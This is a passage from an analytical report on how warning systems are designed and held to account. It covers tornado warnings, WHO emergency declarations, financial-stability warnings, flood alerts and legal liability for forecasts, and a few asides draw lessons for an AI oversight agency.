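The figures for June 2024 cover only 90 warnings, too few to show a trend. For longer periods, *The Tornado Warning Mess* (Smith, 2024) gives a false alarm ratio of 69.4% for 2016–2020 and 66% for 2022. Smith, a meteorologist and persistent critic of the agency, doubts that the public can notice a difference that small and thinks the agency gave up too much detection and lead time for it. He also complains that the agency has moved its detailed statistics behind a login. The agency issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to slides by its director (Graham, 2026). If the 2022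 ratio still held, about 2,000 of them were false alarms.

The earlier and later rows of the table aren't fully comparable, because the agency changed how it measures lead time in October 2007. It used to measure from the warning to the start of the tornado. Now it divides each tornado into one-minute segments and averages their lead times. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that lasted 16 minutes. The warning came seven minutes after it touched down, so its lead time was zero by the old method and 2.65 minutes by the new one. The agency's public documents still described the old method, although the new one had made lead times since 2017 look about 12% better than the old one would have.

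The national average also gives a tornado that breaks branches the same weight as one that destroys a town. Claims Journal (2017) quotes the director of the government's Storm Prediction Center as saying that almost all of the drop in lead time after 2011 involved weaker tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues found that the agency had met its lead-time goal since 2008 for the strongest tornadoes (EF3 or above on a scale of 0 to 5).

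The cost-loss rule makes a higher warning threshold easier to defend when the missed tornadoes are weak, because missing a weak tornado usually does less harm. Smith answers that weaker tornadoes also kill people, and he lists fatal ones in 2023 that forecasters warned of late or not at all. The agency cannot settle the argument with its own data because it doesn't measure how the public responds to tornado warnings and has no official measure of the lives they save.

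In 2026 people also asked whether recent staff cuts had made warnings worse. One April afternoon the local office forecast no chance of tornadoes, and five touched down near Kansas City that evening. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that missed or late balloon launches that morning may have contributed, but an agency spokesperson said its weather models showed no sign of getting worse. After forecasters failed to warn of several storms in the Southwest in October, *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, 2026) argued that such problems were not specifically due to the cuts of the previous two years. That fits the longer record, in which the steepest fall came in 2012–14, but a few bad days can't show whether the cuts have added to the decline.

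### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, the evacuation alarm went off by mistake so many times that people stopped responding. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving up to the evacuation site each time and waiting for residents who never came. One woman said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably a mistake. These false alarms were malfunctions. People may be more forgiving when forecasters tell them that a disaster is unlikely but advise them to take shelter anyway.

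*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best-known statistical evidence. It compares casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with very different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

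That is a large effect, but the study did not observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can only adjust for differences that the researchers measured. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the agency couldn't reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

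An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated in freezing weather brought a much larger penalty. Participants received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that did not freeze.

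According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate effect. Participants followed the advice less when it had given many more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed it or how well they decided. Very few false alarms also led to worse decisions, presumably because advice that seldom recommends salt misses more icy nights. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the probability of freezing, perhaps because a warm night after a 30% chance of ice doesn't look like an error.

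The participants were students with no homes at risk, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real storms. Surveys of people who live with tornadoes give less consistent results. In 2019, University of Maryland researchers published four surveys covering 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a resident's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the resident would take shelter. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and those who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to say they would shelter.

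Another American survey found, like the Maryland one, that people's beliefs about false alarms had little to do with the actual false-alarm ratio in their county. But in this survey the actual ratio did predict how people behaved. The survey also found that people disagreed about what a false alarm is, which may help explain the mixed results. If a tornado misses one town and hits the next, someone in the first town might count the warning as false, whereas the Weather Service counts it as a hit.

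Missed events also reduce trust. In a large regional survey by University of Oklahoma researchers, people who thought the Weather Service missed more events or issued more false alarms trusted it less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a warning.

Together, the studies suggest that false alarms reduce responses somewhat, at least when they are very frequent, but that small changes in the ratio matter little. In the formula above, k is probably positive and small. The evidence therefore gives an agency little reason to miss another fifth of all tornadoes to lower its false alarm ratio by a few points. There are also less harmful ways to protect trust than issuing fewer warnings. One is to publish probabilities, as the road-salting experiment suggests. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends that agencies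 be open with the public about their warnings.

### Late for Ebola, quick for influenza

WHO has declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) only a handful of times since 2007. That is far too few to calculate a meaningful detection rate, so each of its decisions has to be judged individually, against what it knew at the time.

| Event | First report or alert to WHO | Declaration | Days between | What WHO knew at the declaration |
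|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | Mid-April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | About 14 | Fewer than 30 confirmed cases, in Mexico and the United States |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | About 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | About 350 | About 2,500 cases |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 cases, in China and 18 other countries |
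| Ebola, north-eastern Congo | 5 May 2026 | 16 May 2026 | 11 | 246 suspected cases, two of them exported to Uganda confirmed |

WHO's 2014 declaration on Ebola in West Africa is the clearest case of a late alarm. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, called the outbreak unprecedented at the end of March and said in June that it was out of control. By then the virus was spreading in three countries. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June and worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. An independent panel appointed by WHO concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Nobody can calculate how many lives an alarm in June would have saved, because that would have depended on how quickly other countries sent help.

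COVID-19 is a less clear-cut case. When the Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, WHO knew of 17 deaths and fewer than 600 cases, almost all of them in China. The members were divided, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency. A week later the number of known cases was about thirteen times higher, and the virus had spread between people in four countries outside China. The committee had reason to be unsure on 23 January, but the cost-loss rule didn't require it to be sure, because the possible loss was so much greater than the harm from a week's unnecessary alarm.

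The difficulty arose partly because the treaty allowed only two choices, declaring an international emergency or issuing no alert. A milder alert would involve less burdensome precautions, which are worth taking even when an emergency is less likely. During the negotiations that led to the 2024 amendments, states rejected a proposal for such an "early action alert" and instead added a level above the international emergency.

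The influenza declaration of 2009 drew the opposite criticism. WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April and a pandemic on 11 June, and governments bought large amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than six million people. The disease turned out to be mild for most people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money, and journalists found that drug companies had paid some of WHO's influenza advisers. In 2011 a review committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret and for lacking a proper measure of severity.

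The new influenza virus that WHO warned about in April 2009 did spread around the world, so the warning wasn't a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that the true number was between 150,000 and 575,000. WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a virus spread, but most people took the word to mean something very deadly, so WHO could be right by its own definition and still appear to have raised a false alarm.

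The first decision was not obviously wrong either. In April, reports from Mexico described hundreds of cases of severe pneumonia and dozens of deaths. The stronger complaint is that WHO kept the pandemic declaration in place until August 2010, as evidence accumulated that most cases were mild. The rule that justifies issuing a warning also applies to keeping it in force, with updated estimates of the probability and the loss.

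Some observers think that the criticism over influenza made WHO too cautious about Ebola five years later. The timing fits, but the officials' emails are at least as strong evidence that worries about governments and trade made it cautious. Two decisions are too few to separate these causes.

### Financial crises, and warnings that prevent them

Banking crises are rarer than tornadoes and develop more slowly, so the errors are harder to count. Economists often compare indicators using a score that doesn't depend on a threshold. The score is the probability that an indicator was higher in a random quarter shortly before a crisis than in a random calm quarter. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, have estimated the credit gap's score at about 0.8. That is good for a single indicator,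 but an authority relying on it would still make many errors wherever it set the threshold.

Robin Greenwood of Harvard and three other economists studied credit growth and the growth of share and house prices in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When credit and either share or house prices had grown fast over the previous three years, the probability of a crisis within the next three was about 40%. When neither had, it was about 7%. An authority that warned whenever both had grown fast would therefore have had a false alarm ratio of about 0.60, which is lower than the ratio for American tornado warnings.

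If a precaution costs 1 and a banking crisis costs 20, the cost-loss rule justifies the precaution whenever the probability of a crisis is above 5%. If the probability is 7% even in calm times, the precaution is worth taking without a warning, although a warning could still justify stronger measures. This is one way to understand why the Basel Committee allows authorities to keep a capital buffer in place when the credit gap is zero.

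The credit gap misses dangers that come from abroad. Before 2008, credit in Germany was falling relative to GDP, so a body that relied on this domestic indicator would not have issued a warning. But German banks had bought large amounts of American mortgage securities, and the government had to rescue several of the banks.

China is an example of the opposite problem. In September 2016 the Bank for International Settlements reported that China's credit gap had reached 30 percentage points, three times the level at which the Basel formula's recommended buffer reaches its maximum. No general banking crisis followed in the next three years, so by the usual scoring it was a false alarm. But in 2021 China's largest property developers began to default after years of heavy borrowing. Whether the indicator was wrong or early depends on how long a period the warning is taken to cover. If a warning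 gives no period, it can never be counted as a false alarm, so it can't be used to judge how good the agency is.

Warnings are hardest to score when acting on them can prevent the predicted event. A tornado forms whether or not the Weather Service warns of it, so the agency can count its hits afterwards. But if a financial authority warns about reckless lending, and supervisors make banks hold more capital or lend less, the crisis may not happen. The warning then looks the same in the record as a false alarm. Health warnings share some of this difficulty, because an early alarm can help keep an outbreak small.

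In November 2016 the ESRB publicly warned eight countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain, about weaknesses in their housing markets. Several of them later tightened their mortgage rules or raised capital requirements, and none has had a systemic banking crisis since. The warnings may have helped, or the banks may have been strong enough without them, so it would be wrong to count the warnings as eight false alarms or to credit the ESRB with preventing eight crises.

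Researchers can learn a little more by checking whether the weakness existed when the board warned about it, whether banks and governments changed course afterwards, and how similar countries fared without a warning. This evidence is less clear than a radar record. The problem also affects the indicators. If authorities now act whenever the credit gap is wide, and this prevents some crises, the gap will look like a worse predictor in future data.

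## Choosing who is warned and who must answer

Even a timely warning has to reach someone who can act on it. A family can respond to a tornado warning by sheltering in the basement, but it can do little about a country's mortgage lending. A warning about that has to go to a government or financial supervisor, and the law has to specify how the recipient must respond.

### Denmark's three kinds of statement

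Denmark has some of the clearest rules on who is warned and who must respond. Its Systemic Risk Council, which advises on threats to the country's financial system, can issue an observation, a warning or a recommendation, and sets out separate rules for each in a one-page framework.

| Statement | When the council uses it | Publication | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Risks may build up and need close monitoring | Always | Nothing |
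| Warning | There are clear signs that risks are building up | Normally, unless there is a reason for secrecy such as financial stability | Report within three months on what it did about the warning |
| Recommendation | The council has a specific proposal for reducing the risk | Normally, with the same exception | Follow the proposal, or explain within three months why not |

The recipient of a warning doesn't have to change any policy, and could report that it studied the problem and decided to do nothing. The council must then judge whether that answer is adequate. It can shorten the three-month deadline in special cases. If the recipient, such as a minister, rejects a public recommendation, the council must also publish an assessment of what the refusal could mean for the financial system.

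The observation is useful because it lets the council mention a danger early without forcing anyone to respond. States denied WHO roughly this power when they rejected an "early action alert".

Danish recommendations are also specific enough to check. In March 2019 the Systemic Risk Council recommended raising the countercyclical capital buffer to 1.5% from 30 June 2020, and it later recorded that the minister had complied. It has also recommended a 7% buffer on banks' loans to property companies from 30 June 2024. Each recommendation gives a figure and a date, so outsiders can see whether the minister followed it.

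### Act or explain

The European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) recommendations, unlike its warnings, come with an act-or-explain rule. Under Article 17 of the ESRB's founding regulation, the addressee of a recommendation must tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, and must justify any inaction. Each recommendation must also include a timeline. The ESRB has to monitor what happens after a warning too, but the addressee doesn't have to report back.

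The voting rules add to the difference. A warning needs only a simple majority, but a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so the General Board can warn of a problem more easily than it can demand an answer.

The ESRB has no power to enforce its recommendations, so it grades addressees' replies and relies on embarrassment. Under its handbook, ESRB (2016), addressees fill in a form about their own actions. At least two assessors then examine each reply, and nobody assesses their own country or institution. They score each part of the recommendation from 0 for "non-compliant" to 1 for "fully compliant" and take a weighted average. Addressees may either comply or explain why they haven't. One that did nothing scores 1, the same as for full compliance, if the assessors find its explanation sufficient, and 0 if they don't.

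Good reporting can raise the overall grade of a country whose measures are weak. In the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023), a review of six countries' housing policies, the content of a measure counted for three-quarters of the score. Reporting and proportionality (whether the response suited the size of the risk) counted for an eighth each. A country whose measures were "materially non-compliant" (0.25) but which scored 1 on the other two would get 0.44 overall, which is "partially compliant" in the handbook's conversion table.

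The review rated three countries fully compliant, two largely compliant and one, Denmark, partially compliant. Denmark's clear domestic rules evidently didn't guarantee that it would follow European advice. Sweden was rated fully compliant even though it had declined to tighten its rules for borrowers, because the assessors accepted its evidence that most new borrowers could cope with higher interest rates.

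A good grade doesn't mean the danger has shrunk. The same review found that the weaknesses in all six housing markets remained elevated. The assessors checked only whether structural reforms, such as changes to taxes and planning rules, were heading in the right direction. The procedure is also slow. In June 2026 the ESRB was still publishing a compliance report on a recommendation on cyber incidents it had adopted in December 2021.

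In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council may recommend stricter standards to a federal financial regulator, which must impose them or similar ones, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. In November 2012 the council published a draft recommendation on money market funds, after the chair of the securities regulator had failed to win enough votes for her own plan. The regulator adopted reforms in July 2014, and the council never issued a final recommendation. The prospect of having to answer one may have helped bring about the reforms, though the regulator might have acted anyway.

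Britain's Financial Policy Committee can require the two main financial regulators to act on its recommendations or explain why they haven't, and it can give them binding directions in areas that Parliament has approved. In June 2014 it recommended limiting loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of each lender's new mortgages. Both regulators complied. They presumably knew that the committee might ask for the power to direct them if they refused, and in April 2015 the government gave it that power for mortgages to owner-occupiers.

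### One warning, ten years later

Finland's case illustrates the effects and limits of a warning that requires no reply. It was one of eight countries that the ESRB warned about housing in 2016. Finnish homes did not look significantly overpriced, but household debt was high, rising and concentrated in a small group of households. According to *Warning issued by the European Systemic Risk Board to Finland*, published by the country's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, the ESRB considered existing measures appropriate but not necessarily sufficient. It suggested that Finland create new legal tools linked to household income.

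The warning to Finland is based on Articles 3 and 16 of the ESRB regulation, according to the German text, ESRB's *Warnung des Europäischen Ausschusses für Systemrisiken vom 22. September 2016* (2016). Article 17, which requires recipients to act or explain why they haven't, didn't apply, but Finland's finance minister, Petteri Orpo, still replied. According to Customs Today, he wrote that Finland took the warning seriously and listed steps it had already begun, such as a cap on mortgages relative to collateral and a gradual cut in tax relief on mortgage interest.

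Britain's reply to the warning it received was similar. Hammond (2016), writing as Chancellor in *ESRB warning on medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector*, described what the Financial Policy Committee had already done. He also mentioned a new law on the committee's powers over buy-to-let mortgages, but the government had begun consulting on those powers nine months before the warning. Replies like this are polite and informative, but they don't show that the warning changed anything.

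The head of Finland's financial supervisor said that she shared the ESRB's concern and wanted a legal limit on loans relative to income. According to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Finland alerted to household debt*, the central bank had been raising the same problem for years. Its governor also votes on the ESRB's General Board. The warning therefore repeated much of what the central bank already thought, but it may still have been useful because Finnish officials could now cite a European body when arguing with politicians.

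Over the next two years Finland made banks hold more capital and lowered the maximum mortgage from 90% to 85% of collateral, but household debt still rose. In June 2019 the ESRB escalated from a warning to a recommendation, as it did for five of the other seven countries it had warned in 2016. In its *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019), it asked Finland to pass a law, in force by 1 July 2021, limiting the length of mortgages and either debt or debt payments relative to income.

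In 2019 a government working group also proposed a cap on debt relative to income, but the government left it out of the bill. From July 2023, the law that parliament passed limited new mortgages to 30 years, with some room for exceptions. In the meantime the supervisor had recommended that banks keep a borrower's debt payments below 60% of net income, calculated as if the loan had an interest rate of at least 6% and lasted no more than 25 years.

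The ESRB's assessors rated Finland "fully compliant" that September. They looked only at the recommendation to activate income limits, and gave the half about binding limits a weight of zero because Finnish law still didn't allow them. The supervisor's non-binding limit was therefore enough for a full score. This follows the ESRB's method, but the grade alone does not show that the central legal change had never happened.

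In April 2026 parliament moved the law the other way, raising the maximum length of a mortgage to 40 years (Finnish Parliament's *Riksdagens svar RSv 32/2026 rd* (2026)). Orpo, who had answered the warning as finance minister, was now prime minister. His government had proposed 35 years, but a parliamentary committee wanted more. The committee's report, Finnish Parliament's *Betänkande EkUB 6/2026 rd* (2026), records that some experts thought longer loans would support housing sales and construction, while others warned of more debt and a less stable financial system.

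The same law let the supervisor, FIN-FSA, raise the cap on mortgages to 95% of collateral during a downturn, and it decided to do so (*Housing loan cap to be increased to 95% for all borrowers*). Loosening the rules in a weak market can be reasonable, and authorities similarly release capital buffers in bad times. Hypo's *Housing Market Review 2Q2026* (2026), from a Finnish mortgage lender, argues that falling loan balances justified the longer terms, though it notes that borrowers will pay more interest in total. The supervisor must review the higher cap at least once a year, but the 40-year limit has no end date.

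Finland took almost seven years after the warning to set its first legal limit on the length of mortgages, and parliament relaxed the limit less than three years later. It is impossible to say how much of the tightening Finland would have done without the ESRB. Other countries also acted after the 2019 round of warnings. According to ESRB (2022), the Czech Republic adopted a legal framework for limits on borrowers, France activated limits on debt payments relative to income, and Germany gave itself the power to collect data on lending standards. The timing suggests that the warnings may have contributed, but national authorities had their own worries about house prices.

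The parliamentary committee also complained that the Finnish supervisor's non-binding limit works as a binding rule in practice, and that it introduced a debt limit the government had expressly chosen to leave out of the law. Banks follow their supervisor's recommendations because the supervisor has many other powers over them. The ESRB has no such powers over Finland. If a law says that an AI agency "may recommend", the effect will depend heavily on what else the agency can do to the addressee.

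### Health advice that binds no state

WHO can issue temporary recommendations on how states should respond to an international emergency, for example by screening travellers. These are not binding, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, WHO advised against general travel bans. Australia and Canada nevertheless stopped issuing most visas to people from the worst-affected countries, and neither faced a penalty.

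The treaty requires a state that adds its own measures to give WHO its public-health reasons if the measures significantly interfere with travel or trade, for instance by turning travellers away or delaying them for more than 24 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but can't overrule it. States drafted this rule largely to protect one another from needless border closures, so it does little about a government that ignores an outbreak. A state has no equivalent duty to explain why it did less than WHO advised.

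### Two floods

The delay between a warning and a response can last years in finance, but only hours in a flash flood. The floods in Valencia in 2024 and Texas in 2025 show that people can still die after the weather service has issued a warning.

| Place and date | Local time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Valencia, 29 October 2024 | About 7.30 am | The national weather agency issues a red warning, its highest, for rain in parts of the province |
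| | 5 pm | The regional emergency committee meets |
| | 6.43 pm | The river authority emails that flow in the Poyo ravine has reached 1,686 cubic metres a second |
| | 8.11 pm | The regional government sends its first alert to mobile phones |
| Kerr County, 3 July 2025 | 1.18 pm | The National Weather Service issues a flood watch |
| Kerr County, 4 July 2025 | 1.14 am | It issues a flash flood warning, which also goes to mobile phones |
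| | 4.03 am | It declares a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert |
| | 4.22 am | A firefighter asks a dispatcher to send the county's own alert |
| | From about 5 am | Some residents receive that alert, others only after 10 am |

Spain's weather agency could publish a red warning, but only Valencia's regional government could send an alert to every phone, and it did so more than twelve and a half hours after the red warning. About 230 people died in the province, many of them before the alert was sent. The University of Valencia had acted on the forecast the evening before and cancelled that day's classes.

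The regional government blames missing information. The Poyo ravine, which is dry for most of the year, flooded towns where it had hardly rained, so residents had little reason to think a rain warning applied to them. The river authority sent no message about the ravine between 4.13 pm and 6.43 pm, while the water was rising. It is fair to criticise the river authority for this, but the gap in messages doesn't explain the delay of almost an hour and a half after the 6.43 pm email.

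The judge investigating the deaths concluded in 2025 that the alert was late and wrong in content. It told people to avoid travelling in the province, but many victims were at home on the ground floor or in underground garages and needed to be told to go upstairs. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, had spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant and reached the emergency centre only after the alert had gone out. He announced his resignation in November 2025.

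In Kerr County, the National Weather Service sent its most serious type of warning straight to phones about three hours before the worst of the flooding. But it was the middle of the night on a holiday weekend, the signal was poor along parts of the Guadalupe River, and the girls at Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the bank, did not have phones. At least 117 people died in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors from the camp.

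When the firefighter asked for a county alert at 4.22 am, the dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it. Later that month, state legislators heard that the county's emergency coordinator had been ill and asleep until about 5.30 am. The county's chief elected official was out of town, and the sheriff had woken at about 4.20 am. That stretch of the river had no flood sirens, because the county had failed to get a grant for them years earlier and had not paid for them itself. Texas has since passed laws to fund sirens and tighten safety rules for camps.

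Nobody can say how many people an earlier local alert would have saved, particularly in Texas, where the river rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes in the dark. But a stricter duty on either weather service would not have fixed the problem, because both had issued warnings. The failure came at the next step, where the officials who had the power to alert residents were unsure, asleep or waiting for approval.

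A law can deal with some of this. The IHR require every state to keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and Japan's weather law requires mayors to pass on an emergency warning immediately. A drafter could combine these duties by naming an official who must always be reachable and stating what that official must do on receiving a warning, without needing anyone else's approval.

### Public or confidential

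Weather warnings are public by default because the people in danger are usually the ones who can act, and because warning them doesn't make the storm worse. A public warning can still do harm. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, so many people left the Houston area at once that about 100 died in the evacuation, from heat, accidents and a bus fire, far more than the storm killed directly. The authorities were still right to publish the forecast, but they needed to tell people more clearly who should leave and when.

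Banks are a harder case, because fear alone can make one fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It has 10 in cash and loans that will bring in 95 if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only 75 if it has to sell them this week. If depositors stay calm, the bank has 105 and can pay everyone. If they all ask for their money now, it has 85, and the last people in the queue get nothing. Each depositor therefore has good reason to withdraw as soon as the others seem likely to, even if the bank was sound before the run.

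In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The authorities confirmed the support the next day, partly to reassure people, but customers queued outside branches to withdraw their savings. Although the bank already had serious problems, the news gave depositors a reason to withdraw immediately. The run eased only after the government guaranteed deposits.

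Deposit insurance weakens this argument for secrecy, since insured savers have little reason to run. The argument is also weaker for warnings about slow, nationwide problems such as household debt, because there is no single bank to run from. The ESRB's housing warnings don't seem to have caused a panic.

Secrecy can also do harm. American bank examiners normally keep their criticisms confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Depositors knew nothing of them until the bank announced a large loss, then withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Publishing the findings earlier might have started the run sooner, but keeping them confidential meant the bank's managers faced little outside pressure to fix the problems while there was time.

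ESRB's *Warnings* explains that the ESRB decides case by case whether to publish a warning, "bearing in mind that disclosure can help foster compliance". Before publishing, it must inform the addressees and tell the Council early enough for governments to react. It published the three rounds of housing warnings, in 2016, 2019 and 2021, between 67 and 88 days after adopting them, once the countries had been given time to reply. It published a general warning about the financial system in September 2022 after a week, and the 2026 warning about frontier AI after twelve days. The delay seems to depend on how fast the danger is developing and on whether the ESRB wants a country's answer first.

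The confidential emergency warning to the Council makes sense if governments can stop the damage before depositors or investors hear of it. It makes less sense if the people at risk could protect themselves, or if governments have reasons to ignore the warning.

The limits on what WHO may share from states' reports also affect the public. After sharing such information with other states, WHO may publish it if other accounts of the event are already circulating and people need an authoritative one. WHO may therefore have to wait for a rumour to spread before it can publicly confirm or correct it.

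Secrecy also removes the public pressure that "act or explain" depends on. A government that rejects a confidential recommendation may have to explain itself to the European Parliament and other governments, but not to voters. The regulation lets the Parliament invite the ESRB's chair to present a finding that a government failed to comply, but only if the recommendation was public.

Denmark's default, under which the council publishes its warnings unless it has a specific reason not to, seems the better one to copy. A time limit on secrecy would make the exception safer, since most reasons for secrecy weaken once supervisors have acted or the danger has passed. The ESRB's regulation sets no such limit and doesn't require the board to publish even the number of its confidential warnings. So when the board publishes no warnings in a year, outsiders can't tell whether it saw no significant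 danger or warned governments privately and they did nothing.

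## Holding the agency to account without silencing it

An official deciding whether to warn can err by staying quiet about a real danger or by raising a needless alarm, and may also have superiors who would prefer no warning. Courts, review panels and legislatures can hold the official to account afterwards, but officials notice which mistakes get punished, so punishing only one kind encourages the other.

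### A storm forecast in court

On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the Sea Fever and the Fairwind, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service forecast good weather. By late the next morning they were in winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet, according to the First Circuit's opinion in *Brown v. United States* (1986). The storm warning broadcast at 11 am predicted only 40 to 50 knots. The Fairwind sank, killing three of its crew, and the Sea Fever lost a man overboard.

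The families' case depended on a weather buoy whose wind readings had become erratic, so from September the national weather centre stopped sending them to forecasters. One intended replacement drifted away and was not ready in time, and another was lost. The trial judge accepted expert testimony that, with accurate readings, forecasters should have seen the storm early enough for both boats to return to port. In the judge's view, the government had set up a service that fishermen relied on, so it had to run it with reasonable care. Weatherwise puts the award at $1.25 million.

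The appeal court reversed the decision. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, except over a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that the law leaves to officials. The exception applies even if officials abuse their discretion. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that leaving the buoy unrepaired was unreasonable, but held that Congress and the agency, not a court, decide how many buoys, computers and forecasters to pay for. They reasoned that people rely on almost every public service, so if reliance created a duty of care, the exception would cover almost nothing.

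The judges had to distinguish the case from a 1955 one, in which the Supreme Court allowed a claim against the Coast Guard for negligently letting a lighthouse's light go out while the official list showed it as working. The Coast Guard had misled sailors about a fact in that case, whereas nobody had told the fishermen that the buoy was working.

The families also argued that the government should have announced that it was no longer using the readings. The court called this another discretionary choice and thought it reasonable for the agency not to discuss how it produced its forecasts. The agency escaped liability partly because it had said nothing about the buoy. A statute could instead require an agency to publish the known gaps in its evidence. Britain's AI institute, for example, would have had to disclose that it had temporarily lost access to a developer's new models.

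The First Circuit worried mainly that liability would reduce the service. Another appeal court had held the government liable for marking an underwater danger inadequately, with damages of $382,000. The First Circuit asked whether a Coast Guard official who couldn't afford three buoys would then place one and risk being sued, or place none and be safe. This objection is serious where the service is optional, but it has less force against an agency with a duty to warn, because that agency can't lawfully avoid the risk by giving up the work.

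### A duty that never arose

Wording a duty to warn more firmly does not necessarily help plaintiffs. In March 2003 a small aircraft crashed, killing both pilots, and its owner and insurer blamed severe turbulence that nobody had forecast. They sued and lost, even though a Weather Service instruction said that an advisory "will be issued" when such turbulence occurs or is expected. The Department of Justice set out the reasons in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, its 2009 brief asking the Supreme Court not to take the case.

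American courts first ask whether the decision involved judgement or choice, which it doesn't if a statute, regulation or policy prescribes exactly what to do. If the decision did involve judgement, they then ask whether that judgement is of a kind that can rest on social, economic or political policy. Forecasting met both conditions because the meteorologist had to weigh many kinds of data, and the agency's aim of detecting as much severe weather as possible with few false alarms was a policy choice.

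The instruction did create a duty to send the advisory, but only once a meteorologist had concluded that severe turbulence was present or likely. The duty never arose because no meteorologist had reached that conclusion.

Litigation has confirmed the weakness of a duty to warn that the agency judges for itself. A judge can make the agency send a warning it has already decided is due, but can't make it decide that one is due. Officials who worry about lawsuits may even avoid writing down a finding. Even if a legislature tied the duty to a published figure, a plaintiff would still need to prove that the missing warning caused the harm.

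### L'Aquila: a trial about reassurance

In *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) reconstruct the Italian case from more than 1,100 pages of court documents. Their account differs from the usual one in arguments about liability, which is that scientists were prosecuted for failing to predict an earthquake.

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila since October 2008, with more than 100 in March 2009. An amateur seismologist was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, and a magnitude 4.1 tremor followed that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Department of Civil Protection, then arranged for leading experts to meet in the city. In a recorded phone call he described the meeting as a media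 move and said "we want to reassure and calm people".

The experts met for an hour on 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, said that L'Aquila was in a seismic area and that a big earthquake would come sooner or later. The public heard little of this caution. Television stations broadcast an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had given before the meeting. He said there was no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He also suggested a glass of local wine. Six days after the meeting, at 3.32 am, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

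Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with negligence in their public duty of precaution and prevention, and with breaking a law on how public institutions communicate. In October 2012 the trial judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and causing bodily harm and sentenced each to six years in prison. He found that they had assessed the risk too generally, without considering the weak buildings or where people lived, and had given the public incomplete and contradictory information. According to Physics World, he also faulted them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation".

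In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It reasoned that the scientists had only advised the department and had given a scientifically correct analysis, and that De Bernardinis, not they, was responsible for what the department told the public. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports that the court still acquitted him over 16 deaths and upheld his conviction over 13. The supreme court confirmed the outcome in November 2015. Bertolaso, who had called the meeting, was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

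Italy's supreme court accepted that the law imposed a duty of precaution and prevention. But the law didn't specify how to assess risk, so the judges couldn't hold individual scientists to a particular method. Although they applied different law, Italian criminal judges and American civil judges reached a similar result, because a general duty gave them little basis for holding experts liable for their own judgement.

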